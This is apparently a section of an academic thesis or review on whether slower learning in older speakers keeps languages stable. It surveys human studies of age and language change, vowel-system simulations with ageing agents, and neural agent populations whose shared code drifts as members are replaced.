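*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies populations with fixed differences in learning rate, although its agents have no language. They play repeated games in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. Populations with unequal learning rates reached stable and nearly optimal cooperation, even though every agent learned only for its own benefit. The paper's proposed explanation is that slow learners may keep a good strategy long enough for fast learners to relearn it after abandoning it.

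Slow learners might preserve a shared code in the same way, but the two cases differ. Fast learners have a reason to return to a cooperative strategy when it earns more reward than the alternatives, whereas a population can do equally well with many different codes. The agents in these games also keep the same learning rates for life. According to the study, rates that fall over time should help agents settle on a good strategy, while agents with fixed rates only stay near it.

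## Age and language change among human speakers

The idea that learning should slow with age comes from human communities. Children usually master the language around them, while adults who learn a new one tend to keep an accent and make grammatical errors. Research on people partly supports the idea, but much of it concerns how well adults learn a second language and provides little evidence about how much they change their first.

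### When learning slows

Many studies compare the level people finally reach in a second language with the age at which they started. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, explain why this can mislead. If the ability to learn collapses at 15 and mastering a language takes ten years, people who start at six will fall short because they have only nine years before the collapse, even though their ability did not change at six. An advantage for early starters is therefore not enough to prove a critical period, a limited stage of heightened ability, as *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* (2013) also cautions.

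To separate ability from age and experience, Hartshorne and colleagues needed an enormous sample. They wrote an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language and dialect of English, and users shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook. The final data came from 669,498 people aged 7 to 89, who also reported when they began to learn English. The main analysis covered 246,497 people who grew up with English only, 45,067 who learned it mostly in English-speaking countries (immersion learners), and 266,701 who learned it elsewhere. It assumed that grammar grows as follows:

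proficiency at age t = 1 − exp(−E × sum of r over all years from the starting age to t)

Here r is the learning rate at each age, and E adjusts for some groups hearing less English than others. While r stays constant, a learner closes the same share of the remaining gap every year. If E × r is 0.2, that share is 18%, and if r halves, it is about 10%. The researchers let r stay constant up to some age and then fall, steeply or gently, and searched for the curve that best matched all three groups at once. In the best-fitting curve, r began to fall at 17.4 years. This model explained 89% of the variation in average scores, compared with 66% for a model in which r never changed.

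The estimate is later than most previous ones, partly because grammar takes so long to learn. Native speakers kept improving until about 30. People who started English by the age of 10 to 12 could still reach about the same level as people raised bilingual, but later starters did not have enough time to do so.

The formula itself may have favoured a sudden drop, so Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, repeated the analysis with more people and a curve that can also represent a smooth decline. Their four estimates of when the decline begins all fell between 17.9 and 18.3 years, but they too looked for a single curve for everyone.

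In *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) fitted the original data separately for each type of learner and no longer found a single critical age. A steady decline fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and early immersion learners. Only later immersion learners and people who learned outside English-speaking countries showed a break, at 19.0 years for the first group and 18.6 for the second. The researchers attribute these breaks to schooling and doubt that cognitive changes explain them.

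Whether the decline is sudden or gradual matters little for the stability of a language, since adults learn more slowly either way. A more serious complication is that adults learn faster than children in the first months of a new language, perhaps because they use conscious strategies and what they know of their first language. Prior knowledge can also interfere with learning. In *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning*, Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik studied 56,024 adult immigrants learning Dutch and found a stronger decline with age among those whose first language was less like Dutch. A simulated agent whose learning rate depends only on its age has neither the early advantage nor the effects of prior knowledge.

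### Childhood as a time to explore

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, Gopnik (2020) offers a reason why learning would change with age. A learner can exploit what it already knows or explore new options, as a diner can return to a reliable restaurant or try a new one. Exploring is most useful at the beginning, when the learner knows little and has plenty of time to use what it finds. Gopnik argues that human life divides the two tasks by age. Adults feed and protect children, which frees the children to explore, and the children later exploit what they have learned.

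Some experiments support this. In one, participants had to work out which blocks made a machine light up. Children and adults both began by assuming that single blocks lit it. When the evidence pointed to combinations of blocks, children applied that rule to new blocks much more often than adults did. In another, some blocks earned rewards and others brought penalties. After one bad result with, say, a black striped block, adults avoided all black blocks and so never discovered that black spotted ones were fine. Preschoolers kept trying everything and learned the rule.

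Gopnik extends these results to a theory of the lifespan by comparing growing up to simulated annealing, an optimization method that starts at a high "temperature", with large random jumps, and cools until it accepts only small improvements. The early jumps keep it from settling on a mediocre solution. The experiments show that children consider unlikely explanations more readily in some tasks, but they don't show that human development follows this procedure. In Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik calls the comparison a slogan. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) adds that simulated annealing makes no prediction about the learning mechanism.

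Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, tested the cooling analogy on 281 people aged 5 to 55. Participants searched a grid of 64 squares for rewards, with 25 choices per round. Older participants chose less randomly, but age also affected how people generalized from one square to its neighbours and how strongly they favoured unexplored squares. All three changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that cooling is a better description of the shrinking adjustments to a person's whole way of learning than of the decline in randomness alone.

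In neural agents, temperature and learning rate are separate settings, and Gopnik's analogy could justify lowering either one with age.

Under this argument, children might move a language away from their elders' version if they take up new general rules as readily as Gopnik describes. In her example, grandchildren assume that computers work by touch and voice, while their grandmother still assumes that computers use a keyboard, with a few exceptions. *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* (2025) instead suggests that exploring helps children learn the conventions around them. The argument gives a reason for adults to keep a language as it is, but it doesn't settle whether fast-learning children will preserve it or change it.

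### Transmission and diffusion

In 2007 work on how language is preserved, the linguist William Labov distinguished transmission, in which children learn from the adults around them, from diffusion, in which features spread between communities mainly through contact among adults.

The main example is the "short a" of New York City, the vowel in words like "bad". New Yorkers traditionally pronounce it in two ways, depending on the following consonant and even on grammar, so "can" the container has a different vowel from "can" the verb. In *Language acquisition age effects and their role in the preservation and change*, Verhoef and de Boer (2011) cite Labov in support of their vowel simulation. They report that the system remained stable within New York but lost structure and regularity when it spread to four other cities. Labov's explanation is that adults in New York passed the system to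 children in an unbroken chain, whereas mostly individual adults carried it elsewhere.

The Northern Cities Shift, a linked change in several vowels, followed a similar pattern. It was uniform and stable in the Inland North, the region around the Great Lakes, probably because whole communities had migrated there with their children. It was less stable in the Midland cities further south, which again received it from single adults.

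The children of the Inland North faithfully learned a change that was still in progress. Transmission in Labov's sense preserves the detailed pattern of a language, but that pattern can still shift over generations. Distant descendants may therefore speak quite differently from the founders, even where transmission works well.

Labov's comparison also suggests that slow-learning adults help keep a language stable only as models for children. When adults have to learn a new system themselves, they simplify it. But people in the other cities also heard the system from fewer speakers than New Yorkers did. Even children there would have had less to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the effects of age and exposure.

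### Whether adults keep changing

Linguists have long disagreed about who starts language changes. Some think children do, by inferring a slightly different grammar from the one their parents use. Others think speakers of any age innovate and keep adjusting their speech throughout life. Blythe and Croft (2021) compared these accounts in *How individuals change language*, using the recorded history of articles (words such as "the" and "a") in 52 languages.

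Grammatical articles tend to go through a cycle. A language without a definite article starts to use its word for "that" as one. The article later becomes a distinct word, then an affix on the noun, and finally disappears. Indefinite articles go through the same stages, starting from the word for "one". A typical language moves to the next stage about every 1,000 years, and the new form takes perhaps 100 years to spread.

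In the model, each speaker uses the new form some fraction x of the time and updates this fraction after hearing someone else:

new x = (1 − ε) × old x + ε × h

Here h is 1 if the speaker heard the new form and 0 if not, and ε is the impact of one encounter, which corresponds to plasticity. For example, if ε is 0.1, a speaker who uses the new form 20% of the time and hears it once moves to 28%. In the basic child-based account, ε is 1 and updates happen once per 25-year generation, so each child adopts one form and keeps it for life. In the lifelong account, ε is small, but speakers can update after every utterance they hear, up to about ten million times a year.

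Blythe and Croft compared the child-based account with a baseline in which every language changes at the same average rate whatever its speakers do. In populations where everyone has a similar number of contacts, the evidence for the child-based account was weaker than for the baseline by a factor of 10⁴⁴ for definite articles and 10¹³ for indefinite ones.

The reason is population size. If neither form has an advantage, the time a change takes to spread is proportional to the number of speakers. With one update every 25 years, a million speakers would need about 25 million years. If the new form has a strong advantage, it spreads quickly, but larger populations then produce successful changes far more often than smaller ones. The languages in the sample changed at fairly similar rates, even though their numbers of speakers ranged over six orders of magnitude.

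Lifelong learning could fit better than the child-based account, but only if speakers replaced their stored experience surprisingly fast. When everyone had a similar number of contacts, they had to replace it within an hour. When a few speakers had far more contacts than the rest, they had to replace it within days, because a small core then influences everyone else and population size matters less. Such networks also made the child-based account plausible for indefinite articles, but only within a narrow range of settings.

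These results count against the idea that adults' language never changes, but they don't rule out slow change in adults. The figure of 25 million years suggests that fixed adults might make a large community's language more stable than real languages are. Blythe and Croft compared learning once in childhood with updating at a constant rate for life. They also showed mathematically that changes spread according to the same kind of equation when speakers are born, die and vary in how often they interact. But they did not fit a version in which plasticity falls with age, which the stability hypothesis depends on, to the history of articles.

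Their discussion also suggests that a language can stay stable without slow learning. People who adjust quickly will still keep their language as long as everyone around them speaks the same way. A steady supply of people who speak differently, such as newcomers who have not yet learned the language, threatens this stability.

Independent evidence indicates that adults take part in language change. Blythe and Croft cite research showing that historical sound changes resemble the variation in adults' speech but not children's pronunciation errors. People in late adolescence tend to lead the spread of new forms, and a study of Montreal French found that some older speakers also changed how they spoke. The statistical comparison uses only two related features of grammar and leaves out social influences such as prestige.

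### Whom people talk to at each age

People's contacts also change over a lifetime. Infants learn from a few caregivers, older children and adolescents talk to their peers, and adults talk to other adults and pass the language on. In *Language stability and change in age-dependent networks*, Frank and Smith simulated agents that go through these phases. The agents were Bayesian learners, meaning that they combined what they heard with their initial expectations, called a prior. In earlier models of this kind, languages changed rapidly until they reflected the learners' prior. Languages were more stable when contacts depended on age than in the other networks Frank and Smith tried.

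Like Lipowska and Lipowski's agents, Bayesian learners can slow down with experience without any rule about age. But they would do so in any of the networks, so the extra stability presumably comes from the pattern of contact. Whom children learn from could then explain some of a community's stability, even if adults learned as fast as children.

The early phase with caregivers may also prevent the split into separate language communities that Lipowska and Lipowski thought possible, because every child begins with the older generation's language.

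### Children regularize

Children and adults also respond differently to inconsistent speech. In 2005 Hudson Kam and Newport taught people an artificial language in which a small word accompanied nouns only some of the time, with no rule for when. Adults used the word about as often as they had heard it. Children tended to impose a rule, such as always or never using it.

A higher learning rate would not make a neural network do this. If a word appears 60% of the time, a network trained to predict it minimises its loss by assigning the word a probability of 0.6, whatever the learning rate. Lowering the temperature comes closer, because it favours the more common option. At a temperature of 0.5, a speaker with a 60% preference for a word would use it 69% of the time. In this respect children resemble agents with a low temperature, which is the reverse of Gopnik's analogy.

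Regularization has little effect on a language that adults already speak consistently. Where adults are inconsistent, children may replace their usage with something more orderly, and the language then changes because of how children learn. Verhoef and de Boer mention Nicaraguan Sign Language, which arose when a new school brought deaf people together and which children played an important part in forming.

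How children learn also changes well before age 17. In *The role of age and instruction*, Zhang reports on 150 children aged 8 to 13 who learned an artificial language with or without explicit instruction. The 12- and 13-year-olds benefited from instruction more clearly than the younger children.

### Age, schooling and contact change together

Hartshorne and colleagues place the start of the decline in the late teens. Tenenbaum told MIT News that the cause could be biological, but that many people also leave home, start full-time work or specialise at university around that age, which might affect how fast they learn. Chen and Hartshorne found that the later people had started English, the less likely they were to call it one of their main languages. This could be a result or a cause of learning it less well. They also accept that education and social status may distort the results, because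 researchers can't randomly assign the age at which people begin a language.

Even the standard for native ability depends on which native speakers are tested. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* (2020) compares two groups of native English speakers who took the same picture-based grammar test. One group roughly matched the make-up of the British population and averaged 93 out of 100, with a normal range starting at 83. The other was less varied and averaged 97, with a range starting at 89. A late learner who scored 86 would therefore count as native-like by the first group's standard but not by the second's.

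Adults probably learn new grammar less completely than children do, and regular contact between adults and children probably helps to preserve a language's fine detail. But the human evidence does not establish that languages are stable because adults learn slowly. Testing that would require comparing two communities with the same schooling and contacts, in one of which the adults still learned like children. No such pair exists, but an experimenter can simulate one by changing only how fast the old agents learn.

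## Vowel systems passed from slow-learning adults to fast-learning children

In 2011, Verhoef and de Boer compared simulated populations of speakers whose whole language is a set of vowels. In some populations agents learned at the same speed all their lives, and in others they slowed down with age. The model comes from de Boer and Vogt's 1999 paper *Emergence of Speech Sounds in Changing Populations*, which first reported that ageing can help to preserve a vowel system. Each agent learns by adding, moving and deleting entries in a list of vowels, and is not a neural network.

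### The imitation game

Each entry in an agent's list of vowels, called a prototype, describes a vowel by three numbers between 0 and 1: how far back the tongue is, how high it is, and how rounded the lips are. The vowel in "see" is (0, 1, 0) and the one in "food" is (1, 1, 1). The program uses these numbers to compute the vowel's formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels, and adds random noise. A listening agent interprets each sound as the nearest vowel in its own list.

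One game runs as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random, an initiator and an imitator.
2. The initiator says one of its vowels, chosen at random.
3. The imitator finds the nearest vowel in its own list and says that.
4. The initiator finds the nearest vowel in its list to this reply. The game succeeds if it is the vowel the initiator started with.
5. The imitator learns whether the game succeeded.

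If the initiator has two similar vowels and the imitator has only one in that region, the imitator gives the same reply to both. The initiator will therefore often hear the wrong vowel.

After a success, the imitator moves its vowel a small step towards the sound it heard. After a failure, its response depends on the vowel's record. If the vowel has succeeded in less than half of its games, the imitator moves it towards the sound. If the vowel usually works, the imitator leaves it alone and adds a new one close to the sound. (The 2011 paper has the initiator add the vowel, apparently by mistake, since both descriptions from 1999 name the imitator.)

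Both agents also delete any vowel from their lists that has been used at least five times and succeeded less than 70% of the time, and they merge vowels that are too close together. They occasionally add a random vowel. Without these additions, a population could settle on a single vowel, since no game can fail when there is only one.

An agent cannot work out directly which mouth position produces a sound, so it tries a small change up and down in each of the three numbers that describe the position and keeps the best result. The size of this change, the step size, is the agent's plasticity. In de Boer's doctoral thesis, *Self-organisation in Vowel Systems* (1999), an agent forms a new vowel by starting from the middle, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and repeating this procedure. Reaching the vowel in "see" from there takes 50 steps of 0.03 or 150 steps of 0.01.

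These rules produce realistic vowel systems. De Boer and Vogt started 100 populations with empty lists, and 49 of them ended with five vowels. Of those 49, 88% had the same arrangement of vowels as 89% of human five-vowel languages.

### What newcomers do to the vowels

New agents start with no vowels. De Boer started populations with a system of eight vowels and replaced agents at three rates, running the slower ones for longer so that the number of replacements was about the same. Agents ended with an average of 7.0 vowels at the lowest rate, 4.6 at the middle rate and 1.9 at the highest. The populations lost vowels because agents had too little time to learn them before being replaced.

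Keeping the old agents did not solve the problem. When de Boer added newcomers without removing any agents, the population grew from 50 to 235. The original vowels were still recognisable, but many stray ones had appeared between them and disrupted imitation. The older agents also adjusted their vowels towards those of the newcomers.

In these experiments, agents could practise a new vowel without limit. De Boer and Vogt then limited practice to ten steps, reasoning that real speakers cannot rehearse forever. Under this limit, slowing down with age became an advantage. After 15,000 games, when only about 5% of the founders remained, agents whose learning slowed with age won 82% of test games with the founders, compared with 79% when all agents always learned fast and 73% when all agents always learned slowly.

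### The ageing rule

Verhoef and de Boer kept the ten-step limit and the 1999 formula for the step size ε:

new ε = old ε + α × (0.01 − old ε)

An agent starts at 0.03, and each update removes a fraction α of the gap between its current step size and 0.01. After t updates, the step size is

ε = 0.01 + 0.02 × (1 − α)ᵗ

De Boer measures age by the number of games an agent has played. Counted this way, the two ageing speeds in the 2011 study give these step sizes:

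| Games played | Fast ageing (α = 0.02) | Slow ageing (α = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| 600 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

Two further populations did not age. In one, every agent kept a step size of 0.03 for life, and in the other 0.01.

### How much of the population changed

All runs started from the same vowel system, which 50 agents had developed over 200,000 games. The agents then played another 30,000 games, each with a 0.003 probability that a newcomer would replace an old agent. Verhoef and de Boer ran each condition 100 times.

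They write that agents from the first generation were unlikely to remain at the end, but their numbers suggest that some did. If each game replaces at most one agent, 30,000 games bring about 90 replacements, or 1.8 for each of the 50 places. If the program chooses at random who leaves, a founder stays to the end with probability

(1 − 0.003/50)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17

so about eight of the 50 founders would still be there. In the 1999 model, either player could leave after a game. If the 0.003 applies to each player separately, there are about 180 replacements and one or two founders remain.

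The ageing speeds fit the first reading better. With 90 replacements, an agent plays about 667 games in an average lifetime. Verhoef and de Boer chose α so that the sensitive phase would last about a twentieth of a lifetime with fast ageing and a fifth with slow ageing, or about 33 and 133 games. These figures are close to the 34 and 138 games that the formula takes to halve an agent's extra plasticity. On this reading, the population turns over less than twice during the experiment.

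### What ageing preserved

Verhoef and de Boer's main measure, which they call similarity, is the success rate of games between founders and the final population. It therefore corresponds to cross-generational accuracy, not to the language similarity used for neural agents. Another measure, distance, is how far each vowel cluster in the final population lies, on average, from the nearest original cluster.

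| Population | Similarity | Distance | Vowels per agent | Success within the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.719 | 0.792 | 3.05 | 91.0% |
| Fast ageing | 0.774 | 0.686 | 3.43 | 87.9% |
| Slow ageing | 0.768 | 0.692 | 3.35 | 87.8% |
| Always fast | 0.709 | 0.852 | 2.74 | 91.4% |

Both populations with ageing did better than both populations without it on the first three measures. The gains in similarity were only five to seven percentage points, but they were very consistent. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread between runs, was between 1.55 and 1.88 for similarity. If the scores follow bell curves, a random run with ageing would have higher similarity than one without it 86% to 91% of the time. Cohen's d ranged from 0.95 to 1.54 for distance and from 1.01 to 1.66 for the number of vowels.

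Surviving founders could inflate the similarity of a population whose old members barely change. This may explain part of its advantage over the always-fast population, but cannot easily explain its advantage over the always-slow one, where the founders took steps no larger than those of old agents in the other populations.

The ageing populations won fewer games among themselves. Verhoef and de Boer attribute this to the populations' larger vowel systems, since more vowels in the same space are easier to confuse. But the number of vowels cannot be the only cause, because a population in another experiment, described below, kept slightly more vowels than the slow-ageing one (3.45) and still won more games (89.5%).

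### How losing vowels affects the similarity score

Verhoef and de Boer warn that similarity depends on the number of vowels, because agents with fewer vowels have fewer chances to make a mistake. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the founders have N vowels and a later agent has kept k of them exactly, and ignore the noise. When the later agent starts the game, it always succeeds, because the founder knows all its vowels. When the founder starts, the game succeeds only if the later agent has kept the chosen vowel, which happens k times out of N. If each side starts half of the games,

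similarity = ½ × (1 + k/N)

An agent that has kept four of eight vowels scores 75%, and one that has kept a single vowel still scores 56%. The score therefore underestimates the loss, especially in the populations that lost the most vowels. In this respect, Verhoef and de Boer's figures may understate the benefit of ageing.

The formula also suggests that similarity mostly reflects how many vowels survive. In the 1999 experiment, agents kept 5.66 vowels with fast ageing and 5.14 when everyone learned fast. With eight original vowels, that difference alone would raise similarity by 0.033, and the measured rise was 0.035. Compared with the always-slow population, the difference in vowel count would account for more than half of the rise.

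Distance is averaged over the clusters in the final population, so vowels that have disappeared are not counted. The lower distances with ageing therefore mean that the surviving vowels also stayed closer to their original positions.

### A strict cut-off

To check whether the shape of the decline matters, Verhoef and de Boer also tried a strict critical period. Agents kept a step size of 0.03 until a certain age, when it dropped straight to 0.

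| Population | Similarity | Distance | Vowels per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size always 0 | 0.698 | 0.835 | 2.90 |
| Cut-off at 1/5 of expected lifetime | 0.804 | 0.394 | 3.79 |
| Cut-off at 1/2 of expected lifetime | 0.780 | 0.567 | 3.45 |
| Step size always 0.03 | 0.688 | 0.858 | 2.67 |

The cut-off preserved the vowels even better than gradual ageing, especially when it came early. This supports the claim that the benefit does not require a gradual decline in step size. But old agents' step size also fell to 0 instead of 0.01, so the stronger effect may come from old agents no longer moving their vowels at all rather than from the sudden drop.

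The agents in the first row could never move a vowel, so newcomers could learn little except by keeping random vowels that happened to work. They still reached a similarity of 0.698, so a score near 0.7 means very little learning.

The last row has the same settings as the always-fast population in the earlier table, but its score differs by 0.021 from the 0.709 reported there. With 100 runs each, chance would rarely produce a gap this large, and the paper does not explain it. Small differences between the two tables therefore mean little, but the effects of ageing are several times larger than this gap.

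### Why it helps to slow down with age

A learning system must change to take in something new, and each change can damage what it already knows. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, explain that a network with too much plasticity constantly forgets, while one with too much stability cannot take in new data efficiently. Carpenter and Grossberg (1988), in *The ART of adaptive pattern recognition by a self-organizing neural network*, looked for a way to make a single network adapt to significant events and stay stable when events are irrelevant.

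The dilemma takes a different form in a population, which can lose its vowels even if no member forgets any. When the step size was always 0, the founders could not shift their vowels, but most of them left and the newcomers had no good way to copy those vowels. Ageing gives high plasticity to agents with nothing to forget and low plasticity to those that already know the system. Verhoef and de Boer argue that older agents then offer newcomers a steadier target, with less confusion and ambiguity, so newcomers can learn a larger set of vowels.

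Slowing everyone down does not have the same effect as slowing learning with age. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer pronounce a vowel 0.24 apart on one of the three scales, and take turns imitating each other until they agree. If both use the same step size, they meet halfway and the veteran moves 0.12, whether the steps are 0.03 or 0.01. If the veteran's steps are 0.01 and the newcomer's are 0.03, the veteran moves only 0.06. The outcome depends on the ratio between the speeds, as it does in Rita and colleagues' populations.

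Under the ten-step limit, a slow newcomer's second vowel would also often merge with its first, unless later games had already pulled the first one away. Ten steps of 0.01 leave a new vowel within 0.1 of the middle, and agents merge vowels less than 0.17 apart. De Boer and Vogt claimed only that ageing *sometimes* helps, perhaps because its effect depends on limited practice.

### Other models

Verhoef and de Boer point out that a result from one model may be an artefact of that model. *The Critical Period and Preservation of Emerged Vowel Systems*, a 2010 conference abstract, reports the same stabilising effect with a different kind of learner, but gives no figures. Its agents use Optimality Theory, in which a speaker chooses among possible forms by applying ranked constraints, and they learn by adjusting the ranking.

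*The Emergence of Cultural Attractors* (Falandays and Smaldino, 2022) provides more independent support. Its agents send each other points on a square, which can stand for speech sounds, and adjust up to 20 categories to fit the points they receive. They get no feedback on whether they have communicated successfully. In some runs, agents stopped learning at a set age. The earlier they stopped, the more slowly the population's signals changed, because agents that no longer learned gave newcomers a stable model to learn from.

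This benefit had a limit. With the shortest learning period, agents did not have time to learn the population's categories, and they agreed with each other less than with moderate periods. Falandays and Smaldino measured change over intervals of 1,000 time steps rather than from the founders, so their result concerns the speed of drift but does not show whether distant generations would understand each other.

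### What the vowel model leaves out

Verhoef and de Boer built the age difference into their agents, so their model cannot explain why human learning slows down. Even if the slowdown benefits the population, it may have evolved for another reason. One alternative they mention is that natural selection stops favouring the ability to learn a language once people have learned one. Their simulated populations also never meet speakers of another vowel system, whereas the cases behind Labov's distinction between transmission and diffusion all involve such contact.

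Drift works differently here than in a referential game because the vowels have no meanings. A vowel is only a position in a continuous space, and a small shift usually leaves it intelligible. Two vowels cannot trade places the way two words can trade meanings, because a vowel has no identity apart from its sound. A steady target may therefore be harder to maintain in the neural networks Dziewoński used to test the same idea.

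## Replacing members of a neural population: how fast the code drifts

Dziewoński first measured how fast the code drifts in neural populations when all agents learn at the same speed, then tested whether ageing slows the drift. Tessa Verhoef, who co-wrote the 2011 vowel study, supervised the thesis.

### The Leiden game

The agents play a referential game with 625 objects, each with four attributes that have five possible values. The listener chooses among six candidates, so a random guess is correct 16.7% of the time. Messages can be up to ten symbols long and use a vocabulary of 20 symbols, including an end marker.

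Each agent has a speaking module and a listening module that share no parameters. Each agent also has its own optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, so an agent's parameters don't change in batches it isn't part of. Training uses Gumbel-softmax.

An epoch is one pass through 10,240 prepared rounds, in ten batches of 1,024. For each batch, the program draws as many speaker–listener pairs as there are agents, sometimes pairing an agent with itself. In a population of ten, an agent therefore takes part in about 88% of batches and gets about nine updates per epoch. Tests pair every agent with every agent, including itself. Each object is the target in about 16 training rounds, so the tests use familiar objects among new distractors and don't measure success with new objects.

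### Populations without turnover

Dziewoński first trained populations of ten sizes, from 2 to 20 agents, for 500 epochs without replacing any of them. Dziewoński ran every condition in the thesis three times, with different random seeds. Average accuracy ended between 97.8% and 99.2%, and language similarity between 0.70 and 0.83. Smaller populations learned faster, but neither measure rose or fell consistently with size. Similarity was highest with 14 agents and lowest with 18. Rita and colleagues also found no consistent benefit of size when all agents learned at the same speed.

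Agents in the two-agent populations understood their own messages, unlike those in the pairs that Graesser and colleagues trained. The average over all four combinations of speaker and listener was 99.0%, whereas it would have been about 58% if each agent had understood only its partner. The agents probably learned to do this because about half of their training pairs consisted of an agent and itself.

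The large batches may have limited how far the agents agreed. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* compares agents that learn after every round with agents that play 10, 100 or 500 rounds with one partner before each update. Success and agreement both fell as batches grew. The paper suggests that agents with large batches update too rarely and specialise too much in one partner.

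### From epochs to deaths and generations

Turnover begins once the founders have a working code. Every k epochs, a newcomer with random parameters and a fresh optimizer replaces the oldest agent. The periodic replacement follows Cogswell and colleagues, but each of their agents only asked or only answered, whereas each agent here both speaks and listens. The program saves every current agent's parameters just before each replacement.

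With N agents, the conversion is

deaths = epochs / k

generation = (deaths / N, rounded down) + 1

For example, a population of ten agents with k = 10 has had 25 deaths after 250 epochs. It counts as generation 3, although half of its members already belong to generation 4. Each run lasts 5N deaths, or five complete turnovers. Because the oldest agent always leaves first, every newcomer lives for exactly N × k epochs unless the run ends first.

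### What newcomers cost

The rate study used populations of ten that had already learned a code, and varied only k. The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that b of the ten agents know nothing, that any pair including one of them scores 16.7%, and that all other pairs score 100%. Average accuracy is then

(1 − b/10)² + [1 − (1 − b/10)²] / 6

| k | Lifetime in epochs | Whole run in epochs | Accuracy among the living | b that gives this accuracy |
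|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 1,000 | above 90% | below 0.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 500 | about 80% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 65–70% | 2.0–2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 45–50% | 3.7–4.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 30–40% | 4.7–6.0 |

When k is 5 or 10, the loss is about what it would be if each newcomer understood nothing for its first 10 to 13 epochs and everything afterwards. When k is 1, agents are replaced before they reach that age.

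Dziewoński writes that a population scoring 40% has effectively lost its shared language. The average alone does not show this, because five agents with a perfect code and five complete beginners would also score about 38%. Separate scores for pairs of older agents would show whether they still share a code, but the thesis does not give them.

An older experiment with simpler agents produced a similar pattern. In *Language Change in Multi-Generational Community*, Bodík simulated ten agents, each with a scored list of words. They describe objects' positions by direction and distance, and a newcomer regularly replaces a randomly chosen agent. With at least 2,000 games between replacements, the population kept a full working language. Success fell to about 80% at 1,000 games, 60% at 500 and 20% at 200, and was zero at 100 or fewer.

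Bodík also changed the replacement rate during a run. After a long period with a replacement every 50 games, returning to one every 2,000 brought success back to about 99%. But the population did not recover its original language, since nearly all the surviving words had been invented around the end of the fast period.

### How well later agents understand the founders

In the Leiden rate study, cross-generational accuracy with the founders began near 95% and fell at every turnover rate, ending between 25% and 35%. Slower turnover delayed the fall. Similarity to the founders' messages declined in parallel.

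These low final scores mean different things at different rates. With k = 20, living agents understood each other in more than 90% of rounds but could barely communicate with the founders, so their code worked but was no longer the original. With k = 1, they scored only 30–40% among themselves, hardly more than with the founders, so most of them may not have learned any code well. Dziewoński warns that populations at such different levels of accuracy are hard to compare.

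### What a score above chance can mean

A final score of 25–35% is above the 16.7% expected from guessing, but it would take very little common ground to reach it. Suppose that a message tells the listener one fact about the target and nothing else, and that each distractor fits this fact with probability p. The listener guesses among the candidates that fit, and its average success is

[1 − (1 − p)⁶] / (6p)

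If the message gives the exact value of one attribute, about a fifth of the distractors fit it and the listener wins 62% of rounds. If the message only tells the listener which half of the objects contains the target, half of the distractors fit and the listener wins 33%. So a single yes-or-no distinction that founders and later agents both make would account for the final scores.

Such a distinction might be a remnant of the founders' code, but unrelated populations can also arrive at similar solutions. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained separate populations to communicate through sketches made of straight lines. Agents could understand sketches from populations they had never met, and larger populations were better at this. Sketches that strangers understood better also tended to look more like the target image.

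Symbols do not resemble their meanings, so independent agents should arrive at the same code less often in the Leiden game. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which they still can. If some messages take more effort to send than others and some meanings are more common than others, the best plan is to use the easiest messages for the most common meanings. Neither condition holds in the Leiden game, where messages take no effort to send and all objects are equally likely.

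Independent Leiden agents still all receive objects as four numbers from 1 to 5, and the end marker works the same way for each of them. Two populations might, for example, both happen to use longer messages for objects with high numbers. Pairing agents from separately trained populations would show how much success comes from coincidence and would give a better baseline than 16.7%. Dziewoński does not report such a test.

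Message similarity fell along with accuracy, and Dziewoński concludes from this that the code drifted. If accuracy had stayed high while similarity fell, later agents might have been using new messages that the founders could still interpret. The fall in similarity shows that later agents no longer spoke like the founders, which rules out the possibility that the messages survived and only the listeners changed. But it doesn't show whether the remaining success comes from the old code or from coincidence. Similarity also falls when newcomers fail to learn, so at k = 1 it can't distinguish drift from poor learning.

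### Turnover rate and training time

Raising k from 1 to 20 gives a newcomer 20 times as long to learn, which should help preserve the code. But the population also trains for 20 times as long in each generation, which gives the code more time to change. Dziewoński acknowledges this confound.

The drift curves for all replacement rates look similar when plotted by generation. Dziewoński takes this as a sign that the number of replacements matters more than the amount of training. Training time alone cannot explain why populations with k = 1 lost the founders' code within 50 epochs. But the curves could also look similar because the two effects of k roughly cancel out, with poor learning causing most of the drift at fast rates and continued training causing more of it at slow ones. The scores also have a floor near 16.7%, so populations that have lost most of the code will score alike however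 they lost it.

Training a population without deaths for 1,000 epochs and then testing it against a saved copy of itself would help to separate the two effects. Dziewoński's thesis reports no such comparison, so it is unknown how much of the drift at k = 20 comes from turnover. Codes may change even without newcomers. In some of the static populations, similarity between agents peaked and then partly declined after accuracy was already high.

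Dziewoński suggests that future work measure drift both per death and per epoch. Finding out how much drift comes from training alone would also require a population in which no agents die.

### Population size and lifespan

In a second study, Dziewoński fixed k at 10 and compared populations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. Smaller populations kept more of the founders' code through the early generations. By generation 5, populations of every size had drifted substantially, though the smaller ones still kept modestly more of the code. Dziewoński's explanation is that each agent in a small population represents a larger part of the shared language, so newcomers have to conform more strictly. In a large population, individual agents have less influence and more variation can build up.

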